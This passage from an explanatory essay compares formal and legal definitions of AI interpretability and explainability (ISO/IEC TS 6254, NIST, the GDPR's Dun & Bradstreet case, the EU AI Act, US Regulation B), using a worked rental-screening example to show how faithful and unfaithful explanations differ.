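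These results describe the worst case for each type of model and measure how much work a computer must do. A computer can easily find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision by Lipton's linear model with ten thousand features, although no person could work through the model's calculation. A computer could also easily solve the worksheets that many of Slack and colleagues' participants could not solve. Computational complexity is therefore a better guide to what an auditor with good software can find out than to what an applicant can understand.

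### What the formulas leave out

The table compares these approaches with the informal definitions. It omits the constrained formula, which can include anything experts know how to write down.

| Informal requirement | Inference equivariance | Standard Interpretable Model | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user predicts outputs correctly | Yes | Only if the user also learns the formula | No user involved |
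| The user does so efficiently | No | If the chosen class really is easy for that user | Measures computers |
| The user can identify causes | Features that carry the information, which may not be causes | Concepts that the output depends on | Finds changes that would reverse a decision |
| The user can predict the effect of changed parameters | Yes, if the reasoning includes them | Not required | Not required |
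| The result is valuable to the user | No | No | No |

*The Standard Interpretable Model* argues that once someone has fixed the premises, researchers can evaluate a model's formal properties without studying users. This is true of the mathematics, but calling linear formulas manageable is a claim about people, and Slack and colleagues' results suggest that it is often false. The ten-thousand-feature model also passes the averaging test, so a researcher would have to add a limit on the number of concepts and use experiments to set it.

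Value is missing for a different reason, because none of the three approaches measures it. If the agency changed Model A's −3 to +3, so that missed payments counted in a tenant's favour, the adviser could predict its decisions just as well, its score would still be linear, and a computer could answer the same questions about it just as easily, but the model would be much worse for an honest tenant. Similarly, all three approaches can rate Model B as highly as Model A, although a refused applicant can do far more with Model A's formula.

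The agency could write one kind of value into the constrained formula, such as by requiring that every refused applicant could qualify within a year without moving house. That would rule out Model B. But someone has to think of the requirement first, so incompleteness, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, remains a problem.

Murphy's claim has held up in one respect, because every definition here is mathematical but still leaves someone to specify the user, the concepts or the questions. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* says that its own definition is not universal, and *The Standard Interpretable Model* leaves open whether its three premises are enough. His prediction that there will never be a universal definition is much harder to support, since nobody has proved it. The lack of one also matters less than it seems to, since statisticians can define average error exactly without a universal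 definition of a good prediction.

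## Which definitions do laws and standards use?

Laws and standards describe interpretability in words, not formulas, and some of the rules most useful to people whose applications are refused don't use the term. The rules also differ on whether an agency must give the reasons that led to its decision or only reasons that would support it.

### ISO's vocabulary

In September 2025, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the technical specification TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability*. It is a guide to methods for explaining AI systems, meant partly for organisations that have to comply with regulations. Because people in the field use "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently, it adopts "explainability" as the general word.

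The free preview of the published text ends after the definition of explainability, which is the same as in ISO/IEC's public draft of March 2025. The other definitions in the table come from that draft, so their final wording may differ.

| Term | Meaning | In the rental case |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability (published text) | Property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" | The applicant can find out why the agency's model refused |
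| Rationale (draft) | Information, or an analysis of it, on which the system bases its decisions | Model A scored the applicant's history and income too low |
| Justification (draft) | Information, or an analysis of it, that is sufficient to choose the decision | Anyone applying Model A's formula to these facts would refuse |
| Explanation (draft) | A rationale or justification, expressed so that people can understand it | The letter of refusal |
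| Interpretation (draft) | A person's understanding of a rationale or justification | What the applicant takes from the letter |
| Behavioural accuracy (draft) | How well the decisions an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions | 95 out of 100, if Model A serves as the explanation of Model B |
| Simulatability (draft) | People's ability to apply the criteria mentally and obtain the output | Adding 2 and 1.5 and seeing that the total is below 4 |

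Behavioural accuracy means the same thing as fidelity. Simulatability is close to Lipton's notion, but it applies to any information people receive, so people could use it to judge a letter as well as a model. People can form an interpretation by observing the system, without being given an explanation. The housing adviser who has watched hundreds of decisions has an interpretation of the model even if nobody has explained it to her.

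Although "interpretability" appears in the title, the draft defines only "intrinsic interpretability". A model has this property if its structure or content contains its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form. According to a note, a structure with millions of parameters usually isn't intelligible. Model A has intrinsic interpretability, and so does Model B if its list of postcodes is short enough to read.

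### Reasons that caused a decision and reasons that support it

A rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the system's decision process, while a justification identifies causes that are relevant to the decision but may not have affected the process.

When Model A refuses the first applicant, the same facts can serve as both. One year of history and an income of 3,000 lower the score, and together they are enough for a refusal under the formula.

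Suppose the agency uses Model B but defends the refusal with Model A's reasons. The letter correctly states the applicant's history and income, and these facts are enough to refuse under Model A's rule. The agency has therefore given a justification but not a rationale, because Model B never received either fact and based the refusal on the postcode.

A rationale can also fail to be a justification. The second applicant, who had no rental history, lost three points for a missed payment. The missed payment affected Model A's calculation, so it belongs in a rationale. But it isn't sufficient for refusal, because Model A would approve someone with the same missed payment and income who had a long enough rental history.

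The draft counts both rationales and justifications as reasons. Read literally, it would let the agency call Model B explainable because the agency can justify the refusals, even if the justification leaves out postcodes. Miller avoided this problem by separating justification from explanation.

Including justifications has some merit, because a housing ombudsman may want to know whether a refusal was defensible, and Model A's reasons help to answer that. But they don't help an applicant who wants to know what to change, and behavioural accuracy of 95% would make the letter look better than it is. An organisation that says its system is explainable under TS 6254 should state which kind of reason it provides.

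### NIST's four principles

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for NIST, sets a stricter test. The table shows how it applies to the same misleading letter.

| Principle | What it requires | Model B defended with Model A's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process | Met |
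| Meaningful | The intended recipients understand the explanation | Met, if the applicant understands the letter |
| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process | Not met |
| Knowledge limits | The system operates only in conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | Depends on what Model B does with a postcode it doesn't recognise |

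The first principle is deliberately weak. An explanation can satisfy it without being correct, informative or intelligible. The next two principles require those qualities separately, so a letter that is only easy to read doesn't meet all four.

Explanation accuracy differs from decision accuracy, much as Murdoch and colleagues' descriptive accuracy differs from predictive accuracy. Phillips and colleagues accept that an accurate explanation may leave things out. For example, a neuroscientist describes a new finding in detail to a colleague and more simply to a student or a friend. "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" works as both an alert and a brief explanation, even though it leaves out why forecasters expect a tornado. They therefore want flexible measures of explanation accuracy, which researchers were still developing at the time.

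This flexibility makes it harder to say when a short explanation becomes inaccurate. Leaving Model A's weight on missed payments out of the first applicant's letter does little harm, since the applicant had missed none. But a letter about Model B that left out the postcode would be false about what caused the decision. As a rule of thumb, an omission is acceptable only if it doesn't lead the reader to the wrong cause.

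Under the knowledge-limits principle, a system should decline to answer in cases it wasn't designed for. Most definitions of interpretability don't include this requirement. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird-identification program that receives a picture of an apple. It should report that it can't find a bird instead of naming a species. Similarly, Model A should decline to score an applicant who has owned a home for twenty years if its designers considered only tenants. The refusal would show the letting officer that the model wasn't designed for homeowners.

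### "What", "how" and "why"

NIST uses different definitions in its framework for managing the risks of AI, which organisations can adopt voluntarily. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support one another. Each answers a question about the system:

- **Transparency: what happened?** The agency's model received the application and refused it.
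- **Explainability: how did the system reach the decision?** It calculated 2 − 0 + 1.5 = 3.5, which is below 4.
- **Interpretability: why did it reach the decision, and what does that mean to the user?** The applicant has a short rental history and a modest income, which the agency regards as signs of risk.

The last two definitions follow the distinction between mechanism and meaning that Broniatowski drew in NIST's psychological report. They also use "why" in an unusual way. Miller used the word to ask for causes, but under these definitions someone looking for the causes of a refusal would also need the answer to "how".

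*AI RMF 1.0* refers readers to the four principles. A sensible interpretation can still be unfaithful, so anyone who uses the framework's three questions should also apply explanation accuracy to each answer. According to its web page *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, NIST is revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

An agency could therefore send a letter that meets one organisation's definition of explainability and fails another's. Model A's reasons for Model B's refusal would arguably meet the ISO/IEC definition, but they would fail NIST's four principles and would not answer NIST's question of "how" the decision was made.

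### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The agency can choose whether to follow ISO and NIST, but in the European Union it must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person, Article 15(1)(h) entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading case on what that phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

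A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information she received was wrong. That information indicated that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had led the operator to refuse her.

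The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out what information she should receive. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that were assigned the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

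The Court of Justice instead held that she had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the system used. The system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it, but a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

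The words "actually applied" make this a definition by causes. In ISO/IEC's terms, the customer is entitled to a rationale, and a justification is not enough. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual assessment differed from the result it had reported to her, it had to explain how it had reached the actual assessment.

The Court also drew on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. Different language versions of the GDPR describe the information as useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and the Court treated these meanings as complementary. An explanation therefore has to be faithful and also valuable to the person who receives it.

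### Telling people what would have changed the result

The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell the customer how far "a variation in the personal data taken into account" would have changed the result. Researchers would call this a counterfactual explanation, and it brings into the law the idea of predicting how a result changes when the data change.

For the first applicant, the agency could write:

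> We used your rental history, missed payments and income. We would have approved your application with an income of 4,000 or three more months of rental history.

This is more helpful than Model A's formula alone. The Court objected to complex formulas, and one with four numbers may not count as complex. But many participants in Slack and colleagues' study got this kind of calculation wrong.

With Model B, the agency would have to write that it used only the postcode, and that a different income or rental history would not have changed the result. Sending Model A's reasons instead would break the rule.

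The remark doesn't mean that every such statement is sufficient. The Court left that question to the Vienna court. A statement about income alone, for example, would omit that a longer history would also have worked.

The Court also did not say that people must be able to verify an explanation themselves, which was the purpose of the expert's list of other scores. Most applicants given Model A's reasons for Model B's decision would have no cause for suspicion, because the reasons would fit the refusal. The exceptions would be people whom Model B refuses but Model A would approve. Much like the customer in Vienna, they would receive a refusal letter that described their good record.

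### Explanations and trade secrets

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Phillips and colleagues report that Wachter and others consider counterfactual explanations sufficient and argue that they can protect intellectual property, because they don't necessarily reveal a system's inner workings. But Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together may reveal information that a single one doesn't.

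Model A shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the agency gives every applicant an exact score, and three people compare their letters. Their details are those of the first applicant now, the second applicant, and the first applicant six months ago. If a, b and c are the unknown weights on history, missed payments and income, then

a + 3c = 3.5,

b + 3c = −1.5,

0.5a + 6c = 4.

The only solution is a = 2, b = −3 and c = 0.5, so the three letters reveal all of Model A's weights. Each answer would reveal less if it told people only what would have changed the decision, but enough answers would still show where the threshold lies.

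The Court of Justice held that a company must give the information to the data protection authority or a court if it believes an explanation would disclose a trade secret or another person's data. The authority or court weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever granting it would compromise a trade secret.

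This procedure partly makes up for the applicant's inability to check an explanation. An authority with access to Model B could test it on changed applications and find that Model A's reasons were false.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains two easily confused duties that benefit different parties. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In the rental case, the firm that built the model is the provider and the letting agency is the deployer.

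Article 13 combines several of the criteria used to define interpretability. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy and, where applicable, include information that helps the deployer interpret its output. They must also describe any changes to the system that the provider planned in advance. If the firm intends to refit Model A every year, the agency should learn this from the instructions, though not necessarily enough to predict the new weights.

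Article 13 gives the applicant nothing directly. Model B could also satisfy it, since an agency that knows the output depends on postcode can interpret a refusal.

Article 86 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets a person affected by a decision obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The deployer must have taken the decision on the basis of the system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III.

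Unlike the GDPR provision, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. Suppose Model A gives the first applicant 3.5 and a manager decides to refuse after reading the file. The agency would have to explain that the model scored the applicant below the threshold and how the manager took that score into account. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it mainly covers decisions in which a person has a real part, which the GDPR provision leaves out.

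Article 86 also uses a definition by causes, but a looser one. It doesn't mention the procedure "actually applied" or what would have changed the result. A court may well interpret "meaningful" as in the GDPR case, and then false reasons would not be enough.

Whether these articles protect a rental applicant depends on the model's purpose. Annex III doesn't specifically list tenant screening by private landlords, but it does cover systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. The Act's recitals mention access to housing as one reason for this. A model that predicts from payment records and income whether someone will pay the rent arguably evaluates creditworthiness. Model B arguably does too, because it has the same purpose, even though it relies on a postcode, which is poor evidence.

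### When the AI Act's duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 13, for systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
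| Article 13, for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Less certain; the Act's original date was 2 August 2026 |

The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. It postpones Article 13, which is in section 2, but doesn't directly postpone Article 86, which is in the ninth chapter.

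However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU postponed section 1, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. One could argue either that the right already exists for systems on the Annex III list or that it has no practical effect until those rules apply. An applicant refused in October 2026 would do better to rely on the GDPR, if the decision was fully automated.

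### Principal reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit long before the current debate about AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell applicants that they missed the qualifying score (e.g. "You scored 3.5 and needed 4").

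Tenants usually pay rent in advance, so a tenancy generally doesn't count as credit. Suppose the first applicant asks for a loan instead, and the lender uses Model A. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender must choose the reasons it gives from the factors that the system scored, and it can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The US rule requires a rationale, as the Court of Justice does.

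If a decision has several causes, the lender has to decide which were the principal ones. The commentary allows the lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants. The averages below are invented.

| | History points | Missed-payment points | Income points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
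| Average of those who just passed | 3 | −0.6 | 1.7 |
| Average of all applicants | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

By the first method, the applicant falls short by 1 point on history and 0.2 on income, so history is the main reason. By the second, the applicant falls short by 0.5 on history and 1 on income, so income is the main reason. Both are real causes of the refusal, and their order depends on the comparison used, as with Miller's contrasts. A borrower told only the top reason could spend time building a longer history without learning that a higher income would also have helped.

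The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of rental history" as a reason without adding that three more months would have changed the decision. Regulation B therefore defines an explanation by the causes of the decision and doesn't require it to help anyone predict the effect of a change. The commentary does take some account of readers, advising that more than four reasons are unlikely to help them.

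If the lender used Model B, it would have to name the applicant's location as a reason, even if the applicant couldn't see what that had to do with repaying a loan. Giving history and income as the reasons would break the rule, because Model B doesn't score them.

### What a truthful letter would leave unsettled

An agency or lender that openly used Model B could comply with all these rules on explanation. The GDPR and Regulation B would require it to disclose that the postcode determined the decision, and Article 86 probably would too. None of these rules requires the postcode to be a good reason or the model to predict correctly who pays. Of these provisions, only Article 13 requires information about accuracy, and that information goes to the agency.

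The applicant would have to challenge the rule itself under other laws, such as those against discrimination. The explanation would still matter, because someone who believed income caused the refusal would have no reason to ask whether the agency was treating whole neighbourhoods unfairly.
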